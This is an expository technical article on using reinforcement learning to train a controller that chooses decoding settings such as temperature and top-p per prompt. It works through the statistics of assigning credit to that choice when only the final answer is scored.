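# Credit assignment for decoding settings chosen before generation and rewarded only by the final answer

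## How a policy learns to choose decoding settings

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Before writing each token, the model calculates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, and a sampling procedure draws one. A decoding setting, such as a temperature or top-p value, configures that procedure. Developers usually use one setting for a whole model or application. Some researchers instead train a small policy, called the controller, to pick a setting for each prompt before the language model starts generating text.

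Researchers often train the controller that chooses decoding settings by reinforcement learning. The controller tries settings, and training raises the probability of those that brought higher rewards. The reward is usually answer-level, meaning a single score for the finished answer with no rewards for earlier steps. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much of that score to attribute to each earlier choice. The controller chooses a setting before the first token, and the model then makes many random draws before the answer is scored.

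### Sampling, temperature and top-p

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual left-to-right scheme, in which the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The model samples tokens in the same order and adds each one to the context for the next, so an unlucky token near the start stays in the text and alters every later distribution.

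The network's raw output at each step is a score zᵢ for every token i, known as its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the temperature T divides the logits first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Tokens that top-p = 0.9 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | A |
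| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | A, B |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | A, B, C |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely token and higher values spread it more evenly, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The effect on one token is modest, but it adds up over the many tokens in an answer. If these probabilities came up 20 times in a row, the chance of never drawing C would be about 73% at temperature 0.5, 15% at temperature 1 and under 2% at temperature 2.

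Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. It is the limit of temperature sampling as T goes to zero, and in principle it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, cuts off the unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets all other probabilities to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, A and B together reach 0.910, so C drops out and the new probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The cut matters because a real vocabulary has a tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together likely enough to derail a text. The set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when many continuations are plausible, whereas the older top-k method keeps a fixed number k of tokens at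 every step. The last column of the table shows that temperature and top-p interact. When temperature is applied first, raising it can bring back a token that the same top-p value would otherwise have removed.

### Why one setting does not suit every prompt

Mathematics and factual questions have a single correct answer and tend to benefit from a low temperature or greedy decoding, while story writing benefits from variety. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) start from this contrast in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* and note that guides to commercial models already tell users to set the temperature by hand, low for analysis and close to 1 for creative work. Hand-tuning works when someone knows the task in advance and has time to try different values, but a general assistant gets both kinds of request unsorted, along with some that mix the two.

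The best setting can also differ between prompts within a task. One algebra problem may have an obvious solution that randomness can only disrupt, while on another the model's most likely first step leads nowhere and it needs some randomness to find a better one. The best setting also depends on the number of attempts. If a system can write eight answers and needs only one to be right, eight near-copies are a waste, and a setting too erratic for a single attempt may work well. A controller's usefulness depends on how much the best setting varies between prompts within a task, which has to be measured.

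### One decision, one reward

Training repeats the same steps for each prompt. The controller receives a numerical representation of the prompt, often taken from the language model's internal activations, and assigns a probability to each setting in a short list. The training program draws one setting from these probabilities, and the language model writes a complete answer under that setting. A scoring system then assigns the answer a numerical score, and an update rule changes the controller's parameters.

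The controller can be very small. Dhuliawala and colleagues use a three-layer network on top of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights they leave unchanged. They build two versions. The first makes a per-answer choice, picking one temperature at the end of the prompt and using it for the whole answer. The second makes a per-token choice, picking a new temperature before every token. Their update rule works from pairs of answers and differs from the one described below.

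With a frozen language model, choosing decoding settings for each answer is a contextual bandit problem. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) defines a multi-armed bandit as a problem in which an agent repeatedly selects one of several options, called arms, and observes a random payoff. In the contextual version, the agent also gets some information before each choice. Here the arms are the settings and the context is the prompt. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) frames its trained decoding adapters the same way.

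The controller makes only one decision per prompt, so that decision cannot affect later ones for the same prompt. The feedback is also partial, because each attempt produces a reward only for the setting that was chosen.

Freezing the language model makes generation part of the controller's environment. The controller then faces a bandit problem, in which the hundreds or thousands of token draws between the setting and the score are internal to the environment. Each pair of prompt x and setting s has a fixed distribution of rewards. Its mean is the value of the setting, V(x, s), which is the average reward of the answers the model might write to x under s. The gap is the difference in value between two settings on the same prompt. If the language model is learning at the same time, these distributions shift during training. Choosing a setting for each token breaks the bandit form in another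 way, because each choice changes the text on which the next choice is based.

Researchers sometimes also use the word "bandit" for the ordinary training of language models on human preferences, because there too one reward covers one complete response (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In that training, the policy is the language model and its action is the entire text, whereas a controller's action is only the setting, and the text is part of what happens afterwards.

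A system can fix other settings besides temperature and top-p before it writes. Some models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly; in the Qwen3 models that Su and colleagues use, a short switch in the prompt controls this. Chen and colleagues list bandit methods for choosing which model to call, which tool to use and which inference strategy to follow. The mathematics is the same whenever one early choice precedes one final score, although the size of the effect may differ greatly. Switching to long reasoning changes the answer's length and the compute it requires, as well as its chance of being right.

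### From a score to an update

Write π(s | x) for the probability that the controller gives to setting s on prompt x, and θ for its parameters. The aim of training is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average over prompts of

J(θ) = Σₛ π(s | x) · V(x, s)

Nobody knows V(x, s), so nobody can compute this sum. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, gets round the difficulty by using single observed rewards r in place of values:

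θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(s | x)

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number. The gradient ∇ log π(s | x) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the chosen setting more probable. The factor r − b scales the step and reverses it when negative. The rule follows from the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, which makes the gradient of J the average of r · ∇ log π(s | x) over settings drawn from the controller and answers generated under them. One draw therefore gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient. The probabilities of the answer's tokens do not appear because, with a frozen model, they do not depend on θ once the setting is given.

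The reference reward b is the baseline. Suppose a controller chooses between two temperatures with probability 0.5 each, the learning rate is 0.1, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With b = 0, a correct answer raises the probability of the chosen temperature to about 0.525, even on a prompt so easy that every temperature succeeds, and a wrong answer changes nothing. With b = 0.6, which could be the fraction of recent answers that were correct, a correct answer raises the probability to 0.51 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.485.

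Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as b does not depend on the setting drawn. The probabilities π(s | x) always sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(s | x) is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by b. The baseline does change how widely individual updates scatter around their average. Lambert mentions the average reward of the current batch and a moving average as the simplest baselines.

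The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Its average over many answers under one setting approaches the value of that setting minus the baseline, which is what a controller needs. A single advantage also contains sampling noise, the variation in reward between answers to the same prompt under the same setting.

A good baseline should reflect the difficulty of the particular prompt, and there are two common ways to get one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward. When the policy is itself a language model, that second network is typically of similar size and takes up a lot of memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 of them in that work) and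 uses the group's own average as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

GRPO also limits how far one update may move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither changes how answers are compared. When the policy is a language model, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage calculation for rewards of 0 and 1. If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

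A similar method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each answer with the average of the other answers only and skips the division. On the same four answers, it gives 1 and −0.33. The estimate is unbiased because each answer's baseline excludes its own reward.

These group methods can fail when carried over from language models to controllers. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if all the answers in a group come from the same setting, each advantage multiplies the same gradient and the contributions cancel exactly. However much the rewards differ, the controller can learn only from groups that contain at least two settings.

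### Where the score comes from

The reward r has two main sources. One is a checker, a program that tests whether the final answer is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical cases: comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, or running generated code against unit tests. The result is usually 1 or 0. Checkers need a task with a definite right answer, which excludes most essays, stories and advice.

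For those, developers use a learned reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The training data are comparisons. Annotators, or another language model, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The network is generally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which takes the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ to be

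P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the judge chose.

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only from the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, whereas a checker's 1 means that the answer passed. A baseline makes the updates less noisy, and with a learned reward model it also corrects for the arbitrary zero point, which would otherwise determine whether an ordinary answer raises or lowers the probability of the setting that produced it. *DeepSeekMath* makes a related argument for group averages, which compare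 answers to the same question, as the reward model's training data do. REINFORCE uses either kind of score as given, so any errors in a learned model's scores affect the updates.

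## What it means to credit a setting for an answer

When an answer passes the checker, the chosen temperature may have made success more likely, less likely, or neither. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described the general problem of how a program that wins a game of chess should divide the credit among its many decisions. Dividing the credit equally works only if the decisions are largely independent, and Minsky thought that programs limited to such cases would be weak at solving problems. He gave the example of Friedberg's system, which generated random 64-instruction programs for a simple simulated computer. Whenever a program worked, the system made its individual instructions more likely to appear. The system took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the credit assignment, which rewarded instructions individually even though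 a program works through groups of instructions acting together.

Later researchers define credit by influence. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe credit assignment as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. In their introductory example, an agent makes several moves, but only the first determines whether it gets a reward. The later moves in a successful run have no influence, because any other moves would have led to the same reward. For a controller, the action is the setting and the outcome is the reward.

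### Value and credit

Written out in full, the value of a setting s on a prompt x is

V(x, s) = E[R(x, y)], with the answer y drawn from p(y | x, s)

where R(x, y) is the reward for answer y and E denotes the average. Textbooks usually write this as Q(x, a), with a for action. The credit that the setting deserves is its value minus the average value of the settings the controller might have picked:

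C(x, s) = V(x, s) − Σₖ π(k | x) · V(x, k)

The sum runs over every setting k in the controller's list, including s. Pignatelli and colleagues call this difference the advantage of an action. A REINFORCE update uses an estimate of this advantage based on one observed reward.

Value and credit can differ widely. If every temperature solves an easy sum 98% of the time, each has a value of 0.98 and a credit of zero. Some researchers use value itself to measure credit, as *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) does for the steps of a solution. On any one prompt, value ranks settings the same way as credit does, but it makes every setting look responsible for success on easy prompts.

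Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1.0. The gap is 0.10 whatever the controller does, but the credit each temperature receives depends on the controller's probabilities of choosing them.

| Probability of picking 0.3 | Average value | Credit of 0.3 | Credit of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
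| 0.9 | 0.59 | +0.01 | −0.09 |

As the controller becomes more likely to pick 0.3, the credit for picking it shrinks, because 0.3 no longer improves much on the controller's usual choices.

Credit is always measured against a reference. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines it as a contrast between the action taken and a stated alternative, and notes that changing the alternative changes the quantity. A whole controller's measured gain also depends on the reference. With the Qwen3-4B model, the per-answer controller that Su and colleagues trained solved 72.9% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The best single setting solved 71.7%, and a random mixture of the controller's settings solved 71.2%. The controller's gain is therefore 1.2 points over the best single setting and 1.7 points over the random mixture, but each score has a 95% confidence interval of more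 than a point either way.

Influence also differs from correlation. If users set a low temperature for mathematics and a high one for stories, their logs mix the effect of the temperature with the effect of the task. Zhang proves that when an unrecorded factor drove the choice, records of text, action and reward can be insufficient to determine even whether the credit is positive or negative. A controller in training avoids this problem because the setting it draws depends only on the prompt and chance. Training is in effect a randomised experiment, provided that every setting has a nonzero probability of being drawn.

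### Tokens, delay and exploration

Most research on credit assignment in language models is about which part of an answer mattered. Zhang surveys 69 papers on credit for tokens, reasoning steps, tool calls and similar units, and treats the decoding configuration as fixed when modelling a single response. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. After a wrong answer, the language model identifies its first faulty step. The training program then goes back to just before that step and samples several new continuations. Because the continuations share everything up to that point, any difference in reward must come from what follows.

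If this method traces a wrong answer to a sign error in the fourth line, that helps train the language model. But a controller needs to learn how often answers fail at temperatures 1.0 and 0.3, and the sign error may be equally common at both.

Delay is a separate difficulty. Pignatelli and colleagues use the example of an agent that must pick up a key and, much later, open a door with a reward behind it. The learning algorithm has to connect the reward to picking up the key and ignore the irrelevant moves in between. They distinguish delay from low influence, where actions seldom change the outcome, for instance because the environment is highly random.

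For controllers that choose a setting once per answer, the main difficulty is that the choice has little influence on whether the answer is right. However long the answer is, the controller makes no later choices that could share the credit. If the setting fully determined whether the answer was right, one reward would be enough to judge it, even after 10,000 tokens. Length alone does not make the reward noisier either. A 0-or-1 reward is equally noisy for a one-word answer and a long proof if each is right half the time.

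Exploration means trying enough settings to find a good one, while credit assignment means using the results to estimate each choice's influence. A controller can try five temperatures 20 times each on the same prompt and still rank them wrongly because some were lucky. Su and colleagues add a bonus to the training objective for spreading probability across settings. This keeps the controller trying more settings, but it does not make any single reward more informative. The two problems make each other worse, because when bad luck lowers a good setting's probability, the controller collects less evidence about that setting.

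### How luck enters the update

The case against relying on answer-level rewards has three premises:

- The reward depends on the setting only through the text.
- Much of the text could have arisen under several settings.
- The controller usually sees only one or a few answers to each prompt.

The conclusion is that an update largely credits the setting for luck.

The setting usually affects the reward only through the text, because a checker or learned reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input. It gives the same text the same score whatever temperature produced it. Two settings can therefore differ in value only because they give different probabilities to the possible answers. An exception is a penalty on the setting itself, such as a fixed deduction for switching on long reasoning. This penalty is the same every time, so it adds no noise.

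Every temperature above zero gives every token some probability, so any text that is possible at 0.5 is also possible at 1.0. In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) use this fact to choose temperatures while training a language model. They compute how likely each of the model's existing answers would have been at several other temperatures. As temperature increases, this likelihood rises to a single peak and then falls, so temperatures near the peak are also plausible sources of the text. Su and colleagues observe that when the model is nearly certain of the next token, the setting rarely changes which token comes out. For example, if a token has probability 0.99 at temperature 1 and only one rival, its probability at temperature 0.5 is 0.9999. Unlike a temperature above zero, a low top-p value rules out some texts altogether.

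The more two settings' answer distributions overlap, the less their expected rewards can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and moving 10% of the probability from some answers to others would turn one distribution into the other, the expected rewards differ by at most 0.10.

Settings that produce very different texts can also have similar values. With the three-token vocabulary used earlier to illustrate temperature, a run of 20 draws made at temperature 1 is typically about 25 times as probable at that temperature as at 0.5, so a long text can carry clear traces of its temperature. These traces don't help the controller, because its choice of temperature is already recorded. A setting's value depends on how often it succeeds, and two settings could solve 60% and 58% of problems while wording nearly all their answers differently. The argument is sounder if it rests on overlap in rewards.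 Most settings produce both passes and failures on a prompt of middling difficulty, and a pass gets a reward of 1 whichever setting produced it.

Some settings differ greatly in value. Su and colleagues quote published scores of 19.1% without long reasoning and 65.6% with it for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Answers in these two modes have little text in common, and the average gap is over 46 points, so the argument from luck is much weaker here than for a choice between neighbouring temperatures.

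The controller is usually trained on only a few answers to any one prompt, but it applies the same parameters to every prompt, so evidence builds up over a training run. After 10,000 prompts, the controller may provide a good estimate of which temperature is best on average. A developer could get that estimate without a controller by testing a few fixed temperatures. A controller is worth training only to choose different settings for different prompts, and there is much less evidence about how the best setting varies between prompts.

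To see how much of an update is luck, write V̄(x) for the controller's average value on the prompt and split the advantage into three parts:

r − b = [r − V(x, s)] + C(x, s) + [V̄(x) − b]

The first bracket is luck, the difference between this answer's reward and the setting's average. C(x, s) is the credit, and the last bracket is the error in the baseline. The two temperatures in the earlier example have values of 0.6 and 0.5, so if the controller picks each half the time, a perfect baseline is 0.55. With that baseline, if the controller picks the better temperature and the answer passes, the advantage is 0.45, of which 0.40 is luck and 0.05 is credit. If the answer fails, the advantage is −0.55, with −0.60 from luck and the same 0.05 from credit. The better temperature fails 40% of the time, and each failure lowers the probability that the controller picks it again.

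A poor baseline adds another error. If b were 0.40, perhaps the average over all training prompts, either setting would get an extra 0.15 of credit only because this prompt is easier than most.

Pignatelli and colleagues describe methods that try to separate an action's contribution from luck, in which they include random events, noise in the reward and later actions. Plain REINFORCE does not attempt this. The problem also arises when the language model is learning at the same time. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, train a temperature policy alongside the language model and give both the same advantage, computed from the final reward. A correct answer therefore reinforces both the temperature choices and the token choices, whichever of them caused it.

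### When one answer is enough

Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so with a deterministic checker, the reward for that answer is exactly the setting's value. One answer is therefore enough to limit the sign of the credit. If the answer passes, the value is 1, no other setting can do better, and the credit for greedy decoding is zero or more. If it fails, the value is 0 and the credit is zero or less. The size of the credit still depends on the values of the other settings, which can't be determined from the greedy answer.

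Very high temperatures can be nearly as clear-cut. Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which sampling at high temperatures produced incoherent output. If a temperature turns almost every answer into gibberish, anyone who reads one answer can rule that temperature out. The controller gets only the score, and how much it can learn from one score depends on the prompt. If sensible settings solve a problem 95% of the time, a failure is about 20 times as likely under the gibberish setting, so a single zero is strong evidence against that setting, but if they solve it only 5% of the time, a zero is likely either way. A learned reward model may be more informative than a checker if it scores gibberish well below an ordinary mistake.

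### Whether being right on average is enough

REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, so one could object that the luck cancels out and the credit is right on average. This is true. Averaged over settings and answers, the update for a prompt is

α · Σₛ π(s | x) · C(x, s) · ∇ log π(s | x)

The luck averages to zero under each setting and the baseline does not affect the average, so only the credit remains.

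However, this does not determine how many samples the average needs. Samanta and colleagues also start from unbiased estimates of an action's value, which they get by running the model from an intermediate state to the end. The number of samples in their theorem still grows in proportion to 1/(τ² · p²), where τ is the smallest improvement worth finding and p is the share of states that offer one. Halving τ quadruples the number of samples. If only one state in ten offers an improvement, the number is a hundred times larger than if every state did. The theorem is about reasoning in steps, but a controller has the same difficulty when the gaps between settings are small or exist on only a few prompts.

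Training also never applies the average update. It takes a series of noisy steps, each of which changes the probabilities for the next draw. An early run of bad luck can leave a good setting with so little probability that the controller hardly tries it again. Unbiased steps therefore do not guarantee where a finite run will end. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a common trade-off in which replacing part of the observed reward with a prediction adds some bias but reduces the variance. With few answers, the slightly biased estimate can be more accurate.

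The average may also be for the wrong reward. Zhang's conditions for an unbiased estimate apply to a declared target, which includes the scoring system. If a learned reward model scores answers higher for being long, extra samples only make the estimate of the wrong credit more precise. The target matters even with a perfect checker. Su and colleagues score either a single attempt or a group of up to eight in which one correct answer is enough. For the two temperatures with success rates of 60% and 50%, the gap in success rate is 0.10 on a single attempt but about 0.003 when one correct answer in eight independent attempts is enough.

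## Why one answer says little about the setting

Suppose a model solves a problem 72% of the time under setting A and 70% of the time under setting B, and the controller picks each setting half the time. Most of each update is then due to chance, which averages out only over many answers. The number needed depends on how much of the variation in rewards comes from the settings rather than from other sources.

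### Three sources of variation in the reward

Rewards vary during training because some prompts are harder than others, because some settings work better than others on the same prompt, and because the model writes a different answer each time. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, separates these sources. Applied once, it splits the variance of the reward r into variation between prompts and variation within them:

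Var(r) = Varₓ(V̄(x)) + Eₓ[Var(r | x)]

where V̄(x) is the controller's average value on prompt x. Applied again to the answers for a single prompt, it separates the settings from the sampling:

Var(r | x) = Varₛ(V(x, s)) + Eₛ[Var(r | x, s)]

The total therefore has three parts: prompt difficulty, the choice of setting, and sampling noise.

When the reward is 0 or 1, sampling under a setting with expected reward V gives a reward variance of V(1 − V). If the controller picks between two settings with probabilities π and 1 − π, the choice of setting adds π(1 − π) times the squared difference between their expected rewards. For A and B, with expected rewards of 0.72 and 0.70 and equal probabilities, the choice adds 0.25 × 0.02² = 0.0001. Sampling contributes the average of 0.72 × 0.28 and 0.70 × 0.30, which is 0.2058. The choice of setting therefore explains about 0.05% of the variance in reward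 on this prompt.

Prompt difficulty matters once training uses more than one prompt. Suppose half the training prompts are like this one, and the other half are harder, with success rates of 12% under A and 10% under B.

| Source | Variance | Share of total | Variance left by a perfect per-prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt difficulty | 0.0900 | 37.2% | 0 |
| Choice of setting | 0.0001 | 0.04% | 0.0001 |
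| Sampling noise | 0.1518 | 62.8% | 0.1518 |

Real benchmarks have a similar balance between difficulty and sampling noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same law to study how reliably tests compare language models. It finds that a model's success rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. Under that distribution, differences in difficulty between questions account for half the variance of the model's scores, and sampling noise accounts for the other half.

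The balance between sampling noise and variation between questions also depends on temperature. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling noise was larger at temperature 0.8, while variation between questions was larger at 0.2. The total of the two was about the same at both temperatures.

### What a baseline removes

Subtracting a baseline equal to V̄(x), the prompt's average reward, completely removes the effect of prompt difficulty. It does not reduce sampling noise, because subtracting the same number from every reward for a prompt does not change how widely those rewards scatter. On the 72/70 prompt, the variance is 0.2059 with or without the baseline.

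The training program has to estimate V̄(x), often from a handful of answers. It can average the rewards of the whole group or leave out the reward of the answer it is scoring. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the choice hardly matters, because including the answer's own reward in a group of G answers only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, which a higher learning rate offsets.

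Noise in the baseline estimate matters more. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) compares a prompt's own average, which is noisy, with the average over the whole batch, which is steadier but ignores difficulty, and recommends blending the two. In the two-prompt example, the variance of the advantage is 0.242 with the batch average, 0.203 with the average of three other answers to the same prompt, and about 0.184 with the best blend. A perfect per-prompt baseline would reduce it to 0.152, and nearly all of that remaining variance is sampling noise.

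These figures describe the reward, but learning depends on the variance of the update, where the advantage is multiplied by ∇ log π. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of the policy-gradient estimate into parts due to the states visited, the action drawn, and everything that happens afterwards, called the rollout. For a controller, the state is the prompt, the action is the setting, and the rollout is generating the answer. The baseline appears only in the action part.

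If a controller has one parameter, the log-odds of picking A, then at even odds ∇ log π is 0.5 when it draws A and −0.5 when it draws B. On the 72/70 prompt with no baseline, the action part of the variance is 0.126 and the rollout part is 0.051. The action part is large because most answers pass, and each pass pushes the controller towards the setting it drew. A baseline of 0.71 reduces the action part to zero but leaves the rollout part at 0.051. The average gradient is 0.005 in favour of A, while a single estimate with this baseline has a standard deviation of 0.227, about 45 times as large.

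Tucker and colleagues tested whether a baseline that depends on the action as well as the state would do better. They measured the three parts on simulated control tasks, including a point mass and a humanoid robot. With an ordinary baseline and the full observed return, the rollout part dominated, so even an ideal action-dependent baseline would have helped little. They traced the gains in earlier papers to code details that had introduced bias. Their rollouts include the agent's later actions, and a per-answer controller takes no later actions, but the algebra is the same. Subtracting the exact value of each setting would still leave the 0.051 that comes from writing the answer.

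### How many answers it takes to see a gap

The direct way to measure a gap is to write n answers to the prompt under each setting and subtract one pass rate from the other. The answers are independent, so their variances add:

Var(measured gap) = [V_A(1 − V_A) + V_B(1 − V_B)] / n

Suppose setting A passes a prompt 72% of the time and setting B passes it 70% of the time. With n independent answers per setting, the difference between their observed pass rates has a variance of 0.4116/n. With one answer per setting, the standard error is 0.64, or 32 times the true gap of 0.02. There is a 21.6% chance that A passes and B fails, a 19.6% chance of the opposite, and a 58.8% chance of a tie.

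The true gap equals two standard errors when n = 4 × 0.4116 / 0.02², or about 4,100 answers per setting. With that many answers, the measured gap has the right sign about 98% of the time but exceeds two standard errors only half the time. Raising the second figure to 80% takes more than 8,000 answers per setting.

Now take a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time under one setting and 50% under the other.

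| | 72% against 70% | 90% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Variance from the setting | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Sampling noise | 0.2058 | 0.17 |
| Share explained by the setting | 0.05% | 19% |
| Answers per setting for a gap of two standard errors | about 4,100 | about 9 |
| Information per reward | 0.00035 bits | 0.147 bits |

With a gap 20 times as large, the number of answers needed is nearly 500 times smaller. Most of that reduction comes from the larger gap, because the number needed falls with the square of the gap. The rest comes from the lower sampling noise at a 90% success rate.

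If the two settings answer different prompts, differences in difficulty add more noise. Wang calculates the size of this effect for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one answer per problem, a difference has to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant if the analysis pairs the two models' results by problem, and about 11 points if it doesn't. Averaging over many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The same formulas apply to two settings of one model, so a single pass through a benchmark of this size cannot reliably detect a two-point gap.

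### The same example in bits

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) argues that credit assignment is hard when actions carry little information about rewards, which is different from rewards being rare. For example, adding a constant to every reward gives the agent a non-zero reward at every step but doesn't make the task easier to learn.

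They measure the difficulty by the mutual information between action and return, given the state. For a controller, this is the average over prompts and settings of

D(p(r | x, s) ‖ p(r | x))

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if learning which setting the controller picked would not change anyone's prediction of the reward. Arumugam and colleagues call a task information-sparse if the average stays below a small threshold for every policy that training might start from.

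On the 72/70 prompt, the uncertainty about the reward is 0.86872 bits before learning the setting and 0.86837 bits after, so the reward provides about 0.00035 bits of information about the setting, whereas one bit would be enough to identify it. A pass raises the probability that the controller had picked A from 50% to 50.7%, and a failure lowers it to 48.3%. On the 90/50 prompt, a pass raises the probability of the better setting to 64%, and a failure lowers it to 17%.

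These figures agree with the sample sizes. Across the two settings, about 4,100 answers per setting at 0.00035 bits each give a total of a little under three bits, and so do nine answers per setting at 0.147 bits each.

Wang observes that a checker returns only one bit after the model has done a lot of work. Almost all of that bit reflects which answer the model happened to write. The information about the setting also shrinks as the controller picks one setting more consistently. If it picks A 99% of the time, each reward on the 72/70 prompt carries about 0.000014 bits about the setting, roughly 1/25 of what it carries when the controller picks each setting half the time.

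### How much temperature changes accuracy

In ordinary use, neighbouring temperatures typically differ by about two points on average. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models at temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on questions about supplied documents. With 32,000 tokens of context, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst temperature was about 2 points, and the difference rarely exceeded 3. Temperature 0 was best in 54 of 90 combinations, and a higher temperature was best in the other 36. These small differences are probably overestimates, because the best of four noisy measurements will be higher than the worst even if temperature has no effect.

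Temperature has almost no average effect on some newer and larger models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions with four models of 31 to 120 billion parameters. The share of questions with complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points, and no change was statistically significant.

The effect can be larger for some models. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for six models on mechanical engineering tasks. Success rates hardly changed for two Gemma 4 models but fell from 54% to 42% for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model.

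Some models lose much of their accuracy above temperature 1. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, six models lost between 17 and 38 points from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The lost accuracy came from answers that hit the length limit or never stated a result. Later training also affects the size of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3, built from the same base model, lost 19.

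La Rosa also compared plain sampling with methods that cut off unlikely tokens, including top-p. For the models that kept their accuracy, almost every difference at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 was within 3 points. However, each task had only 50 questions, and the upper confidence bound on the largest gain was 9 points. The experiment therefore found no benefit from truncation at ordinary temperatures, but it could have missed one several times larger than the gap between 72 and 70.

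The settings controllers choose between also differ little in average accuracy. On MATH, the best single setting in the experiments of Su and colleagues beat a random mixture of their settings by half a percentage point. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the best single setting solved 11.4% and the mixture solved 10.5%, with confidence intervals of more than two points either way.

### What averages over a benchmark can hide

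Two settings with similar average success rates can differ greatly on individual prompts. Suppose that on 52.5% of the prompts, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%, and that these rates are reversed on the rest. The benchmark scores are then 71% for A and 69% for B, the same two-point gap as in the 72/70 example. But a controller that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart and chose the better setting for each would solve 90%.

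The better temperature can change from one question to the next, because greedy decoding either always solves a given question or never does. If a model solves a question 60% of the time at temperature 1, greedy decoding is either 40 points better or 60 points worse on that question. Two temperatures with the same average score can therefore differ greatly on individual questions. A controller has to predict whether greedy decoding will solve each new question.

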